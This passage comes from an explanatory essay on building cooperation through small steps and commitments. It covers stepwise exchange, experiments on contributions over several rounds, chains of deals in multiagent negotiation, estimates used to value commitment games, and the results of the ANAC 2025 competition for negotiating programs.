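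If d × v is 1 or less, the steps could not shrink and would soon use up the 100 hours, so the parties exchange nothing. With v = 2, this happens when d is 1/2 or less, and with v = 1.5, when d is 2/3 or less.

### The problem of the last step

The schedule in the table has no last step. If both parties know which step is the last, each will cheat on it, because there is no future cooperation to lose. Expecting this, they will also cheat on the step before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first step. Even rounding to whole hours causes this problem, because it creates a last step.

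A small outside penalty can make the plan work. Suppose a party that breaks the schedule loses 1 in reputation, and an hour is again worth 2. The last step can then be 1 hour. The step before it can be 2 hours, because a cheat would lose both the penalty of 1 and the later gain of 1. Working backwards, the earlier steps can be 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. These six steps total 63 hours, so a first step of 37 completes the 100. A penalty that could protect only one hour in a single exchange can therefore protect 100 hours over seven steps.

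Marx and Matthews showed in 2000 that a bonus for finishing can have the same effect. Duffy and colleagues tested a version in which three people each hold six chips. A chip is worth 10 cents to someone who keeps it, or 5 cents to each of the three if it goes into a common account. The project is complete when the account holds twelve chips, and each person then gets 70 cents from it instead of the 60 that twelve chips would otherwise pay.

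In a single round, nobody would give more than two chips to complete the project, since two chips cost 20 cents and raise that person's payout from 50 cents to 70. Three people giving two chips each cannot reach the twelve needed, so in theory nobody gives anything. With four rounds, each person can give one chip per round and stop for good if anyone misses a turn. The final chip is worth giving because it costs its owner 10 cents and raises their payout from 55 cents to 70. Someone who follows the plan ends with 90 cents, while someone who stops giving ends with 70, 75, 80 or 85 cents, depending on the round in which they stop. Without the bonus, the final chip would return only 5 cents to its owner, so nobody would give in the last round, and therefore nobody would give in the earlier rounds either.

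### Giving chips in one round or four

Duffy and colleagues ran both versions in Pittsburgh, each with and without the bonus, with 60 people in each of the four combinations. Everyone played 15 games and changed partners after each one. Another 60 people played with four rounds and no bonus, and did not learn what the others had given until the game was over.

| Version | Average chips per group | Average in the last five games |
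|---|---|---|
| One round, bonus | 3.02 | 1.83 |
| Four rounds, bonus | 6.51 | 4.97 |
| One round, no bonus | 2.65 | 1.29 |
| Four rounds, no bonus | 5.16 | 3.25 |
| Four rounds, no bonus, no news of others | 4.15 | 2.52 |

Groups gave about twice as much when they had four rounds instead of one, but few finished the project. With the bonus, 38 of 300 groups reached twelve chips in four rounds and none did in one round. Without the bonus, 18 did in four rounds and 1 did in one round. Giving also fell with experience in every version, so people were not learning to trust each other from one game to the next.

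Playing four rounds raised giving even without the bonus, so the bonus mattered less than Marx and Matthews's theory predicts. That looks like support for Schelling. In the four-round games without a bonus, people did respond to each other, giving 34% of the time if another member had given in the previous round and 9% if nobody else had.

The fifth version is evidence against his view. People who could not see what the others were doing had no way to test anyone's good faith, yet they produced about 60% of the increase in giving from one round to four. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people may give more over four rounds because they have four chances to give by mistake. The remaining difference of one chip was not clearly significant, but with only four sessions of each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. With only six chips, people also had little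 room to start with a small gift.

### Should the first step be large or small?

The schedule of 50, 25 and 12.5 hours begins with the largest step, which is an odd way to build trust. That schedule comes from a model in which each party already knows what the other wants. A party that doubts the other's honesty has a reason to start with a small step.

Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is honest, and that a dishonest B would cheat immediately. Exchanging all 100 hours at once would give A an average of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. If A starts with 5 hours and continues only if B does its part, the average is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 5 = 37.

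But a dishonest B who looks ahead will do the first 5 hours and cheat on the other 95. The small test catches only people who cheat early, so A still has to keep each later step small compared with what follows it.

Some experiments support starting small. Duffy and colleagues report that Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) split the stakes of a single prisoner's dilemma between two plays. Cooperation and earnings rose, and putting the smaller stakes first helped. Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson found something similar in games where one person invests and relies on another to return a share.

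Steps can also grow if the early ones make it more costly to end the relationship. Chisik (1998) models two countries that lower tariffs with no outside enforcer. As their firms specialise and build capacity useful mainly for trade with the partner, ending the relationship would cost more, so the countries can sustain lower tariffs than they could at the start.

### When nobody can step back

In many cases, a step changes the level of cooperation from then on. Lockwood and Thomas mention countries that destroy weapons and fishing nations that scrap boats. Making such steps irreversible helps cooperation because a party can't go back on them. But it also harms cooperation, because the party can't punish a partner by reversing its steps and can only threaten to take no more.

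Suppose two parties each choose a level of cooperation. Each period, a party receives the other's level minus half the square of its own. If both choose the same level, the best is 1, which gives each party 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per period. Let d be 0.8.

If the two parties can reverse their steps, they can both go to 1 immediately and threaten to return to zero forever if either cheats. A party that cheated would receive 1 once and nothing afterwards, whereas cooperating is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5. If they can't reverse their steps, going to 1 immediately fails, because one party could stay at zero and receive 1 in every period, and the other couldn't retaliate by returning to zero.

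They do best by starting at 0.4 and rising to 0.5, 0.56, 0.59 and so on, approaching 0.8. Near that level, one more small step lowers a party's own payoff by about 0.8 times as much as it raises the other's, and the other's matching step comes too late to be worth more than that loss. Each party's payoff starts at 0.32 a period and approaches 0.48.

The shortfall is small here, and it disappears as d approaches 1. *Monotone games with positive spillovers* (Gale, 2001) studies a wide class of games in which actions can only rise, and treats each rise as a partial commitment. Lockwood and Thomas say Gale's results imply that, in a game like theirs, parties who take turns and don't discount the future can eventually reach the best level.

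On this theory, patient parties would do better with reversible steps. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, tested both this prediction and its opposite with 129 students at Caltech and Columbia. In groups of three, each member received 20 units per period to keep or add to a common stock. The stock never wore out, and every period it paid each member four times its square root. After each period, the game had a one-in-four chance of ending, decided by a die roll. In one version, members could take back up to an equal share of the stock; in the other, they could take back nothing. Other students played in groups of five.

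The best stock for a group of three is 576. If people respond only to the current stock, the theory predicts 64 when contributions are irreversible and about 7 when they are reversible. Anyone who adds a unit to a reversible stock expects the others to respond by giving less or taking some out. But if people reward and punish past conduct, and are patient enough, only a group with a reversible stock can follow the best path.

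Groups built significantly larger stocks when contributions were irreversible, by an order of magnitude according to *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*. Whether or not contributions were reversible, people gave more at the beginning than the theory predicts. Groups that could take units back then did so until the stock was close to the low prediction, while the others kept adding smaller and smaller amounts and ended above 64. Both kinds of group still built up too little and did so too slowly.

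The results from Battaglini and colleagues are good evidence that binding contributions can help ordinary people, who seem to have made little use of the punishments that would let them cooperate without such commitments. Binding helped because nobody could take out what others had put in. The results aren't evidence for small steps, because the study did not vary the size of the steps.

### Projects and concessions

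The model in Admati and Perry's *Joint projects without commitment* (1991) is less encouraging. Two partners take turns paying towards a project and can't recover what they have paid. As Lockwood and Thomas summarize the model, nobody contributes anything if neither partner would pay the whole cost alone. Under these rules, the two homeowners in Schelling's example would contribute nothing to a drainage ditch that costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of them. The result is efficient if the partners instead make pledges that fall due only when the total covers the cost, which is a form of conditional commitment.

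The order of moves matters in that model, and the result may disappear if the partners contribute at the same time. In Lockwood and Thomas's own model, taking turns makes hardly any difference when the parties are very patient.

Small steps can also protect negotiators who expect to eventually sign an enforceable deal. In *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004), a concession improves what the other side would get by walking out, and walking out wastes part of the gain.

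For example, two sides are dividing 100 and expect to settle at 50 each. Either can go to an arbitrator, who gives each side what the other has already conceded, splits the rest equally and charges each side 5. If A opens by conceding 40, B can go to the arbitrator and get 40 + 30 − 5 = 65. If A concedes only 10, arbitration gives B 10 + 45 − 5 = 50, which is no more than B expects from continuing the talks. B can then safely concede 20, and they can take turns conceding up to 20 at a time until the whole 100 is divided.

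If arbitration cost each side 25, A could safely concede 50 at once. Parties may therefore concede slowly because arbitration is cheap, not because they are stubborn or distrustful.

### Ruling out one's own actions

A party can also bind itself by ruling out some of its own future choices, without giving anything away. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing to supply, and each shop's unit sales equal 42 minus twice its own price plus the other shop's price. If they set prices independently, each charges 14 and earns 392.

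One shop could bind itself never to charge less than 15. It would then charge 15 and earn about 394, while the other shop would do best by charging 14.25 and would earn about 406. Both would gain, although their customers would pay more. They would earn 441 each if both charged 21, but if only one shop bound itself to charge at least 21, its rival would charge 15.75 and the bound shop would earn only 331.

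Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) analyse this kind of commitment in general in *Bilateral commitment*. Two players can rule out some of their own actions, stage by stage, and then choose from what is left. In some games they can secure a result better for both than any equilibrium without commitments. In a 2006 version, Bade and colleagues add that the results players can secure this way are generically inefficient, meaning they fall short of the best except in special cases.

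In Bade and colleagues' model, going step by step gains the players nothing, since they can secure the same results with any number of stages. Only the choice in the final stage counts, so a shop can't raise its minimum price a little at a time and rely on its rival to follow. Small steps do help in the exchange of hours, probably because each hour brings an immediate gain and the exchange has no known last step.

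This power also doesn't help A and B if they exchange their hours only once. If A rules out every choice except working 100 hours, B still does best by not working, because A's commitment doesn't depend on what B does.

Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, shows that players can do better when they can commit to whole strategies for a game with several rounds. Suppose A and B can each work an hour for the other in each of two rounds. A binds itself to do nothing in the first round, and to work in the second only if B worked in the first. B will then work in the first round, because it gives up 1 and gets 2 later, and A also gains 1. In Renou's model, such commitments can make the outcome efficient even in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. They require someone who can hold A to its plan after B has worked, and Schelling's two donors had nobody to do that.

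## Can a chain of small deals reach the best overall result?

Schelling's two donors were stuck because neither could rely on the other to pay. Even when everyone keeps their word, a chain of deals can stop too early because no pair of parties wants to make the next deal. Computer scientists have studied this problem with programs that trade items or tasks one deal at a time.

### Three parties who get stuck

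A, B and C each hold one item, and each can use only one. Each values its own item at 6, the next party's item (B's for A, C's for B and A's for C) at 10, and the remaining item at 0.

| | A's item | B's item | C's item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Value to B | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Value to C | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The three parties start with a total of 18. If each passes its item to the party that wants it most, each party ends up with 10, and the total rises to 30.

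Now suppose that only two parties can deal at a time. If A and B swap, A gets an item worth 10 and B gets one worth 0, so their joint value falls from 12 to 10. It also falls to 10 if B just gives its item to A, and to 6 if A just gives its item to B. The other pairs face the same choices. Every two-party deal therefore lowers the pair's joint value by at least 2, and a side payment can't make up the loss because it only moves money between them. Parties who accept only immediate gains stay at a total value of 18.

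A pair that looked further ahead could accept the loss. After A and B swap, B holds an item useless to B but worth 10 to C, and C still holds the item B wants. If B and C then swap, their joint value rises from 6 to 20. The first deal loses 2 and the second gains 14, so the total again rises by 12.

B takes the risk. The first swap costs it 6 and brings A only 4, so even if A pays B the whole 4, B needs at least 2 of the 14 from the second deal. If B and C split the 14 equally, B gets 7 and comes out ahead without any payment from A. But C may offer much less than half, since B has no use for what it holds, or C may no longer want to trade. With an equal split and no payment from A, B should make the first swap only if the second has more than a 6 in 7 chance of going through. With a payment of 4, a 2 in 7 chance is enough. (Both thresholds would be a little lower if B could buy its old item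 back, for which A would want at least 4.)

The equal split also leaves C with 13, while A and B together have 17, so each party would rather let the other two go first, like the landowners who wait to sell last. C could remove B's risk by committing in advance to the second swap, but then all three would in effect have signed the three-way deal.

*Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* (Dunne, 2011) gives two reasons why a party might refuse any deal that leaves it worse off for now. The other side may stop making proposals, which would make the loss permanent. The party may also be unable to search far enough ahead to see how the deal would benefit it later. Dunne compares such offers to a chain letter that asks people to send $10 to each of five people on a list and promises larger sums later. Ignoring the letter is reasonable caution, because nobody can tell when the chain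 will break.

### Deals of any size

The three parties would not get stuck if they could all sign one deal. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) proves a general version of this for any finite number of parties and indivisible items. Each party puts a value on every bundle it could hold, and accepts a deal only if it gains more than it pays. If the parties can make deals of any size, every chain of such deals ends at the largest possible total value.

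The proof has three steps:

1. Some set of payments makes a deal acceptable to everyone in it exactly when the deal raises the total. If everyone gains more than they pay, the total must rise, because the payments cancel out. If the total rises, the parties can choose payments that give each of them an equal share of the increase.
2. There are only so many ways to distribute the items. Since every deal raises the total, the parties never return to an earlier distribution, so they must eventually stop.
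3. If they stopped below the best total, a deal that moved them straight to the best distribution would raise the total. By the first step they could all accept it, so they would not have stopped.

This is a precise form of the Coase argument. Endriss and colleagues concede that it may look almost trivial, since a single huge deal could reach the best result directly. It is valuable because it covers every sequence of allowed deals, so no early deal can trap the parties, and if they run out of time, they still have a higher total than when they began.

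The conditions are demanding. A party may need enough cash to pay out almost everything it gains from the items. The theorem also assumes that nobody spoils a good deal by hiding how much they want it. And the parties have to find the right deal, when three parties can divide 20 items in about 3.5 billion ways.

Without payments, the guarantee is weaker. An item worth 4 to its owner and 7 to someone else may stay with its owner. Endriss and colleagues show that the chain still ends at an efficient result if the parties are willing to accept deals that leave them no better off but help another party. Such parties resemble the "benign" parties in Hyndman and Ray's theorem.

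### Simple deals and dead ends

Programs often use only simple deals, because there are far fewer to consider. Endriss and colleagues describe four types that the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm distinguished in 1998. One party can pass another a single item or a set of items, two parties can swap single items, or several parties can pass single items among themselves. Each type allows progress in some situations where the other three don't. Even programs that can use all four types sometimes stop short of the best overall result, because reaching it may require a deal that combines several types.

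The three-item example needs a deal among several parties. In another example, from Endriss and colleagues, one party values its two items at 7 as a pair, and a second party values the pair at 8. The owner would lose 4 or 5 in value by giving up one item, but the buyer values either item alone at only 3, so they can't trade the items one at a time. They can trade both together for 7.5.

Endriss and colleagues also prove that almost any deal can be necessary to reach the highest total. For any deal that doesn't split into separate deals among separate groups, however complicated, they can choose the parties' values so that it leads from the second-highest total to the highest, and every other deal from the same starting point brings a loss. They can do this even if extra items never make a party worse off, or if each party only sorts bundles into good and bad. Any rule that limits the size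 of deals will therefore sometimes keep the parties from the highest total, however much time and money they have.

The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often. If an item's value doesn't depend on what else its owner holds, so that a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values, the parties can always reach the best total by selling one item at a time. Suppose A, B and C could each use every item they held. B's item would be worth 6 to B and 10 to A whatever else they owned, so B could sell it to A for 8. In the same way, C could sell its item to B, and A could sell its item to C. These three sales would bring the total to 30. In the original example, an item's value does depend on what else its owner holds, and the first sale fails because it leaves A with two items and a use for only one, and B with none.

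If items affect each other's value only within groups of three, for example, deals of up to three items are enough to reach the best overall result.

Two-party swaps can also be enough without money if people's tastes have the right pattern. Suppose everyone owns one house and the houses form a line, for instance from smallest to largest. Each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* (2019) proves that swaps which benefit both sides then always end at an efficient result, though they can't reach every result that would improve on the start. The three-item example doesn't fit this pattern because each of its items is somebody's last choice, whereas the middle of three houses in a line can't be anyone's last choice.

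### How long the chain can be

Even when a chain of simple deals leads to the best result, it may be extremely long. If the parties will accept losses along the way, they never need more single-item transfers than there are items. Dunne shows that the chain can be much longer if every transfer must raise the total.

In his smallest example, A starts with nothing and B with four items. The best result gives A items 1, 2 and 4, which would take only three transfers if the parties accepted losses. But the values make every distribution off the following route worthless.

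| Deal | Transfer | A then holds | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Nothing | 1 |
| 1 | Item 1 to A | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Item 3 to A | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Item 2 to A | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Item 1 back to B | 2, 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Item 4 to A | 2, 3, 4 | 6 |
| 6 | Item 3 back to B | 2, 4 | 7 |
| 7 | Item 1 to A again | 1, 2, 4 | 8 |

For two parties and m items, where m is at least 7, Dunne proves that the shortest acceptable chain can have at least

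(77/256) × 2ᵐ − 2

deals. With 20 items, that is 315,390 deals instead of at most 20.

Dunne admits that the values behind this result are highly artificial. Under the more realistic assumption that extra items never make a party worse off, his bound falls to 613 deals for 20 items but is still 630,781 for 40. These are worst cases, and he leaves open how long a typical chain would be. When the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, the parties again never need more deals than there are items.

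Limiting the number of parties in a deal can have the same effect. In one of Dunne's constructions, four parties with 60 items can reach the target in a single deal if all take part. If at most three can take part at a time, they need at least 1,023 deals, and if only two can, no acceptable chain exists. Finding out in advance whether a chain of acceptable single-item deals exists is also hard. Even for two parties, this problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving every case would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known.

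A chain of deals can also fail to reach its target when parties insist on fairness at every step. Frank and Suksompong (2026), in *Reconfiguration in Fair Division Revisited*, study parties who exchange items one for one. They call a distribution fair if, whenever one party envies another, removing a single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. Even when the starting and target distributions are both fair, every sequence of exchanges between them may pass through an unfair one. This can happen even if the parties relax the standard along the way to allow the removal of any fixed number of items.

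In the two-party example, one valuable item has to change hands in exchange for many small ones. If too many of the small items move first, one party envies the other, and if the valuable item moves too early, the other party becomes envious. But if the parties could have reached both distributions by taking turns to pick their favourite items, and each party holds the same number of items in both, there is always a route on which removing two items would end any envy.

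### When commitments only accumulate

In these models, a party that receives an item can later pass it on or give it back. But in the game Benac and colleagues propose, a promise stays in force until the end, so only some of the models' results apply.

A chain of two-party deals can also reach a dead end. Suppose the clinic is worth 30 to each of the three parties, and each gives up 10 by making its promise of staff, repair or passage. If all three make their promises, each gains 20. But a deal between the first two leaves each of them 10 worse off until the third joins, so parties who accept only immediate gains never start. In the version that Benac and colleagues tested, each deal has only two parties, so the three can't all sign together. Looking ahead helps here too. The third party gains 20 by making the last promise, so the first two can expect it to join. As in the earlier clinic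 example, though, it may demand something extra first.

Dunne's extremely long chains do not arise here. They are long because items go back and forth, whereas here every deal that changes anything adds at least one permanent promise. With 20 possible promises, there can be at most 20 such deals.

The guarantee of reaching the best total does not carry over either, because two steps of the proof fail. The first step holds only if a deal does not affect bystanders, which is true when they care only about the items they hold. But a promise can harm a bystander, as a tariff cut for one country can harm another.

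The third step assumes that the parties can still reach the best result from any position. In the poison pill example, a partner who looks only at immediate gains accepts the added promise, and the pair is then stuck at 45 instead of 60, even if they can pay each other. If the partner had handed over an item instead of making a permanent promise, the partner could buy it back. The item would be worth 25 to the partner and 10 to the proposer, so both would gain from a sale at any price in between, and the sale would bring the total to 60. The same would be true of a promise that the two could agree to cancel.

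## How programs value an unfinished set of commitments

The partner who accepts the poison pill makes a mistake by considering only the immediate gain. To judge a binding offer properly, a program needs two continuation values, one for the set of commitments with the deal and one for the set without it.

In a small game, a program can calculate both exactly by working backwards from the last turn, but the work grows very fast. Suppose ten parties can each make five promises, and a deal can add up to two from each side. On an empty table, each side can add none, one or two of its five promises, which gives it 16 choices. A proposer therefore has 16 × 16 = 256 possible offers for each of nine partners, or about 2,300 in total. Two turns allow several million sequences of offers, and three turns allow several billion. Many sequences lead to the same table, so a program can save work by solving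 each table only once. But 50 possible promises still make 2⁵⁰ tables, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and the value of each also depends on how many turns are left.

### Three quick estimates

Benac and colleagues tested three estimates that a program can calculate almost instantly. All of them start from party n's current payoff, which is what it would get if the game stopped now:

R_n = the sum over all goals of G_gn × S_g.

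As before, G_gn is what goal g is worth to party n, and S_g is the share of the goal that the parties have achieved. A party that values an unfinished set of commitments by its current payoff alone ignores the rest of the game.

The upper bound adds everything good that could still happen:

U_n = R_n + the sum, over the goals that n likes, of G_gn × (1 − S_g).

A party that uses it assumes that all its good goals will be met in the end and that no further harm will come.

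The lower bound adds harm instead:

L_n = R_n + the sum, over credible harms, of G_gn × (1 − S_g).

A goal is a credible harm to party n if n dislikes it and no other party whose promise is still missing would lose by completing it. Because of this second condition, n doesn't have to fear that others will hurt themselves just to hurt it.

Suppose a quarry firm offers a village a deal. The firm will build a bypass, which is worth 12 to the village, and open a new pit, which is worth −8 to the village and makes money for the firm.

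| Estimate | Village refuses | Village accepts | Apparent gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current payoff | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Upper bound | 12 | 4 | −8 |
| Lower bound | −8 | 4 | 12 |

The village gets 4 from the deal under each of these estimates, so they differ only in the value of refusing. The current payoff is right if a refusal ends the negotiation. The upper bound is right if the village can get the bypass later without the pit, and the lower bound is right if the firm can open the pit with someone else's consent and leave the village without a bypass.

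If the pit costs the village 15 instead of 8, the deal is worth −3. Only a village that uses the lower bound will accept, because it compares −3 with −15. A party that is more optimistic about the future is therefore harder to satisfy.

The upper bound includes the full value of all good goals from the start, so new promises can only lower it or leave it unchanged. A proposer that uses it therefore never rates a deal as an improvement. It gives the same score to every offer that doesn't lower the bound, and its tie-breaking rule determines which one it makes.

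### Which estimate worked where

Benac and colleagues generated random games with ten parties and 15 goals. Each goal was worth between −30 and 30 to each party in balanced games, −8 to 30 in mostly positive games, and −30 to 8 in mostly negative games. They added poison pills to some of the mostly negative games. They also varied how closely the parties' interests aligned, how many promises a goal needed, how many hidden factors shaped the parties' preferences, and the share of goals that were all-or-nothing (0%, 15%, 30% or 50%). They generated 50 games for each combination of settings, for a total of 6,400 small games, in which each party had one or two possible promises, and 6,400 large games, in which each party had five.

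For the small games, the researchers could compare each party's payoff with the payoff from exact play. Errors were largest in balanced games and smallest in mostly positive ones. They were also larger when interests conflicted, and generally grew with the share of all-or-nothing goals. The current payoff came closest to exact play in balanced games, while the upper bound was closest in mostly negative games and the lower bound was closest in mostly positive ones. The upper bound did clearly better when there was a poison pill to avoid.

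The large games were too big to solve, so the researchers compared the parties' total payoff with a baseline without talks, in which each party makes whichever promises would suit it best if nobody else acted. The table gives the average difference from that baseline.

| Large games | Current payoff | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests, balanced | 14.5 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
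| Conflicting interests, mostly negative | 5.7 | 12.4 | −185.8 |
| Conflicting interests, mostly negative, poison pill | −12.8 | 11.6 | −196.6 |
| Conflicting interests, mostly positive | 46.9 | −260.5 | 53.7 |
| Similar interests, balanced | 9.1 | −49.5 | −13.5 |
| Similar interests, mostly negative | 4.4 | 3.1 | −2.9 |
| Similar interests, mostly negative, poison pill | −4.0 | 2.5 | −24.7 |
| Similar interests, mostly positive | 3.1 | −252.6 | −3.9 |

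Benac and colleagues correctly conclude that no estimate is best everywhere. The current payoff came first in four of the eight rows and never fell more than 13 below the baseline, while each of the other two estimates fell far below it in at least one row. When the type of game is unknown, a program should probably use the current payoff, even though it is a crude estimate.

The −260.5 is an average of four very different results. The loss was 4.6 when no goals were all-or-nothing, and 158.2, 312.0 and 567.3 as their share rose to half. The published margin of ±239.9 is labelled "standard error", but it matches the spread among these four figures, so the loss isn't due to chance. The upper bound assigns no gain to supplying the last missing promise, which is probably why a party that uses it does so badly when a goal is worth nothing until it is complete.

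The lower bound's losses of nearly 200 may come partly from the definition of a credible harm. As written, the definition counts a harm as credible when the only missing promise is the party's own, because no other party has to promise anything more. In the clinic example, a village that used the lower bound would treat the loss of its warehouse as certain and might hand it over for nothing. Such cases should be common, since in half of the generated games about five in six linear goals need only one promise. They would do the most damage when other parties want what hurts the party making the promise, which is consistent with the far larger losses when interests conflict.

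### Whose success the scores measure

The parties in these games are selfish, but the scores for the large games add up everyone's payoffs. Suppose the quarry firm gains 17 from the deal and the village loses 3. If the village accepts because it wrongly believes that the pit will be dug anyway, it does worse than if it had refused, but the total rises by 14 and that rise counts in favor of the lower bound.

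The measure for small games has a different flaw. It adds up the absolute difference between each party's payoff and its payoff under exact selfish play, so if an estimate led all ten parties to a better result than exact play, the improvement would count as error.

All ten parties in each game used the same estimate, so the results don't show which estimate a single negotiator should use against opponents who reason differently. A test of that would change one party's estimate at a time and record that party's payoff.

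### Games built from position papers

The researchers also tested the estimates on their five games built from climate position papers, which had 22 parties and about 200 rounds each. Most goals were good for most parties, and most were linear.

| Method | Total payoff compared with no talks |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | 26.6 |
| Current payoff | 18.9 |
| Upper bound | −82.7 |
| Language model | −2,237.0 |

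The three estimates rank in the same order as in the generated games with mostly positive goals and conflicting interests. The gains are small, however, since 26.6 shared among 22 parties is about 1.2 each.

These five games all come from one negotiation. Benac and colleagues had a language model convert the same position papers five times, with the same list of goals, to see how much the results varied. On average, only 55% of the actions that appeared in either of two conversions appeared in both, even after the researchers merged close paraphrases. For the links between goals and the promises they need, the figure was 26%. The value that a country placed on a goal was identical in 58% of cases. The spread of 9.8 around the lower bound's average therefore shows how much the lower bound depends on the conversion.

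The papers came from a role-play exercise, probably the two-day simulation of talks on moving away from fossil fuels described in the Salata Institute's *AI Negotiation Challenge at Harvard* (2025). In executiveeducation.blog's *Navigating COP30*, a team that represented Vietnam there recalls starting with a position paper on its country's stance, alliances and red lines. Its members had never taken part in a real climate conference, and they used AI to help with analysis and drafting. Such a paper gives a fair idea of what a country might ask for at the start, but it's a much weaker guide to how many points each goal is worth, which the calculations depend on.

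The language model in the table was GPT-5-mini. On each turn it received the rules, everyone's values and the current promises, and had to name a partner and an offer that the partner would accept. If it broke the format, the software replaced the faulty part with an empty offer or a random partner. Benac and colleagues conclude that language models alone are uncompetitive in such games. Their evidence comes from one small model, used without training or any search through future turns, and far stronger models are now available.

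### A competition with linked deals

In the 2025 league of ANAC, the competition for negotiating programs, one program at a time took a central role and bargained with several others in sequence. Its score depended on the combination of deals it made. Unlike the parties in Benac and colleagues' games, it knew only its own preferences.

ANAC's rules, *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2025* (2025), explain the problem with an example. Claire wants to have dinner with two friends on different days. She phones Ace first, then Bo, and won't cancel a date once she has agreed to it. A single dinner is worth 0.5 to her on Monday, 0.7 on Tuesday and 0.4 on Wednesday. Dinners on Monday and Wednesday are together worth 0.9, and any other pair is worth 0.3.

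If Claire agrees to Tuesday with Ace, she gets 0.7, and a second date would add nothing. If she agrees to Monday, she gets 0.9 if Bo can come on Wednesday and 0.5 if he can't. Monday is better if Bo is more than 50% likely to agree to Wednesday.

*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) sorts many of the entries by how they dealt with this uncertainty. Pessimistic programs act as if they will make no further deals, so they would choose Tuesday. Optimistic programs assume everything will go to plan, so they would choose Monday. Contingent programs estimate the chances of later deals and choose accordingly.

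ANAC's "pessimistic" approach is the same as using the current payoff. The lower bound has no equivalent in Bo and Claire's negotiation because Bo can't impose a date on Claire, whereas the quarry firm may be able to open its pit without the village.

The need for foresight can vary a lot between the league's tasks. In Job Hunt, the central program negotiates salary and office days with several employers, and only its best deal counts. An early deal can't hurt it and sets a minimum that later employers have to beat, so it can bargain hard.

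In Target Quantity, a buyer wants exactly ten units, and its score falls towards zero as it buys more or fewer. The example in the rules has four sellers, each of whom would prefer to sell four units and can sell up to five. The buyer could aim to buy five units from each of two sellers, or four, four and two from three. Even a buyer that ignores later deals will do reasonably well if it buys as much as it can from each seller until it has ten. Planning ahead helps near the end, for example if the buyer has eight units and the third seller insists on selling four. According to ANAC, the last seller is in a stronger position than the first, because the buyer has no other seller left to buy from.

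The number of possible combinations of deals was a serious obstacle. In *Automated Negotiation League 2025*, Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag (2025) calculate that three opponents with 100 possible deals each allow a million combinations, and five opponents with 1,000 each allow a quadrillion. The second figure is almost as large as the number of tables of promises in Benac and colleagues' large games.

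### What the winners did

Seventeen teams entered, and twelve reached the final. A program's final score was the average of its results in the central role and as one of the opponents.

| Place | Program | Final score | Central role | Opponent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tie) | RUFL | 0.399 | 0.714 | 0.084 |
| 1 (tie) | SAC Agent | 0.399 | 0.733 | 0.064 |
| 3 | UFunAtAgent | 0.382 | 0.686 | 0.078 |
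| 4 | A4e | 0.369 | 0.650 | 0.087 |
| 12 | CARC2025 | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.094 |

Scores in the central role determined the ranking. The last-place program scored highest in the opponent role, but the programs' scores in that role differed only slightly.

RUFL, a contingent program described by Seo, Nguyen and Wang in *Utility Fit Lookahead Agent*, builds a tree of possible deals, with one level for each opponent still to come. It gives every branch a probability and works backwards to an average value for each deal it could make now. When the tree gets too big, it stops at a fixed depth and assumes no deals beyond that point. During talks, it rejects every offer until the last moment while tracking how quickly the opponent concedes, then makes one offer based on how far it expects the opponent to concede.

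The probabilities in the tree come from a softmax formula, which gives more weight to branches with a higher value for RUFL. A simplified version for Claire shows a weakness. With a moderate setting of the formula, agreeing on Monday has an average value of 0.83 and agreeing on Tuesday 0.61, so she would rightly consider taking the risk. But agreeing on Wednesday averages 0.84, slightly more than Monday, even though it leaves her worse off if Bo refuses. This happens because the formula assigns the fallback a lower probability when its value is lower.

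SAC Agent learned by trial and error how quickly to lower its demands as time runs out. Aydoğan and colleagues class it as pessimistic, along with UFunAtAgent, and say that ignoring future deals limits such programs' performance. The results don't really support them. These two programs came joint first and third, and SAC Agent had the best score in the central role, while the contingent program ProbaBot came eighth. (The organisers' slides do list SAC Agent's learning method among the ways of looking ahead, so the classification isn't clear-cut.)

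Memory limits may have affected the rankings more than how the programs accounted for the future. Aydoğan and colleagues name five programs as examples of having more combinations than memory could handle, and those five finished in the last five places.

The final ranking also differed a good deal from the qualifying round, reported in ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025). ProbaBot was second in the qualifying round, and UFunAtAgent rose from eleventh there to third in the final. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because every finalist played the central role more than 20,000 times in each of two final runs. A program's rank seems to depend on the tasks and opponents it meets. Similarly, in Benac and colleagues' tests, the best estimate depends on the type of game.

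### Factories that buy and sell at once

ANAC's supply-chain league makes the problem harder by running the negotiations at the same time. Each program manages a factory that buys materials, makes and sells products, and pays a penalty if it fails to meet a contract. In the simpler track, goods spoil overnight, so each day's profit is almost independent of other days' profits. In the standard track, factories can store goods and negotiate delivery dates, so today's contracts affect what they can sell later.

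The winning programs mostly did not value the whole set of contracts. AS0, which won the standard track, sets a minimum price from its expected production and storage costs, so that every contract should add to its profit. CostAverseAgent, one of three joint winners of the simpler track, prioritizes avoiding losses over making high profits. Aydoğan and colleagues note that simple rules suited to the task beat detailed modelling of opponents for the second year in a row.

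Progress has also slowed. Every finalist since 2020 had outperformed the previous year's winner, but in 2025 the previous winner of the simpler track scored 1.0915 and the best new program scored 1.0896. In the standard track, only AS0 beat the previous winner. This may mean that judging contracts one by one is close to the best a program can do in this market, or only that nobody has yet found a practical way to plan further ahead.

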